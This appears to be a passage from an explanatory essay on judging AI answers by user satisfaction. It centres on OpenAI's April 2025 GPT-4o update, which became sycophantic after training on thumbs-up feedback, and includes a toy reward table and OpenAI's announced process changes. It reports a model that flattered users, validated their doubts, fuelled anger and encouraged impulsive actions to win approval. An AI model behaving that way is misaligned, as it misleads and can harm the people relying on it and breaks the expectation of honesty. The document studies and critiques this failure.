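The same approach can work for AI answers, where behaviour is harder to interpret. If a user reads an AI summary above search results and then spends a minute on a web page below it, the summary may have failed to answer the question or may have made her curious to learn more. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a pop-up to collect users' ratings of these summaries, from 1 to 5, for 6,589 searches. The researchers trained a language model to interpret each action in light of the search and the summary before predicting the rating. It did better than the other methods they tested, both on these data and on a smaller set from a laboratory study.

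A satisfaction rating is a less reliable measure of quality for an AI answer than for a comedy video, because a user can be satisfied with a false answer. She may discover the mistake long after the survey pop-up has closed, or never. Asking for the rating after she has checked or acted on the answer would take longer but record a better-informed judgement.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows what can go wrong when a developer trains directly on users' quick judgements. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April and explained its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

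The company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal that came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen:

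total reward = primary reward + w × thumbs reward

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but unwelcome | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The honest answer scores higher overall when w is below 1, and the flattering one scores higher when w is above 1. The primary signal rates the honest answer higher at every value of w, so checking that signal alone would not reveal a problem.

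The contribution of the thumbs data is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that this had probably amplified the problem. Unlike the platforms' surveys, which go to a random sample, the buttons collect feedback from whoever chooses to press them, so strong reactions may be overrepresented.

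OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal it had used in training. A model that had learned in training to win approval by flattery would do well in the trial too.

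Several expert testers said that the updated model "felt" slightly off. These testers spend considerable time talking with each new model and know OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it chose to launch because users had responded well. It later said that launching was the wrong call.

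The testers' opinions were closer to reflective judgements than a tap on a button, but the case is limited evidence for reflection because the testers also had more experience than most users and a different idea of what the model should do. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that strange models are common during development and that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them, so relying on such impressions feels risky.

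OpenAI announced these changes to its process:

- It would formally treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process, and the company would improve its other evaluations and user trials.
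- Some updates would first go to users who had volunteered to try them and give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it described as often useful. Ryan Lowe, a former employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

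Giving testers more power to block a launch will help only if their misgivings reliably predict problems. One failure that they partly anticipated doesn't show that they do, since testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI could check by having testers record their concerns and the probability of serious problems before every launch, including those they approve of, and comparing these forecasts with what happens.
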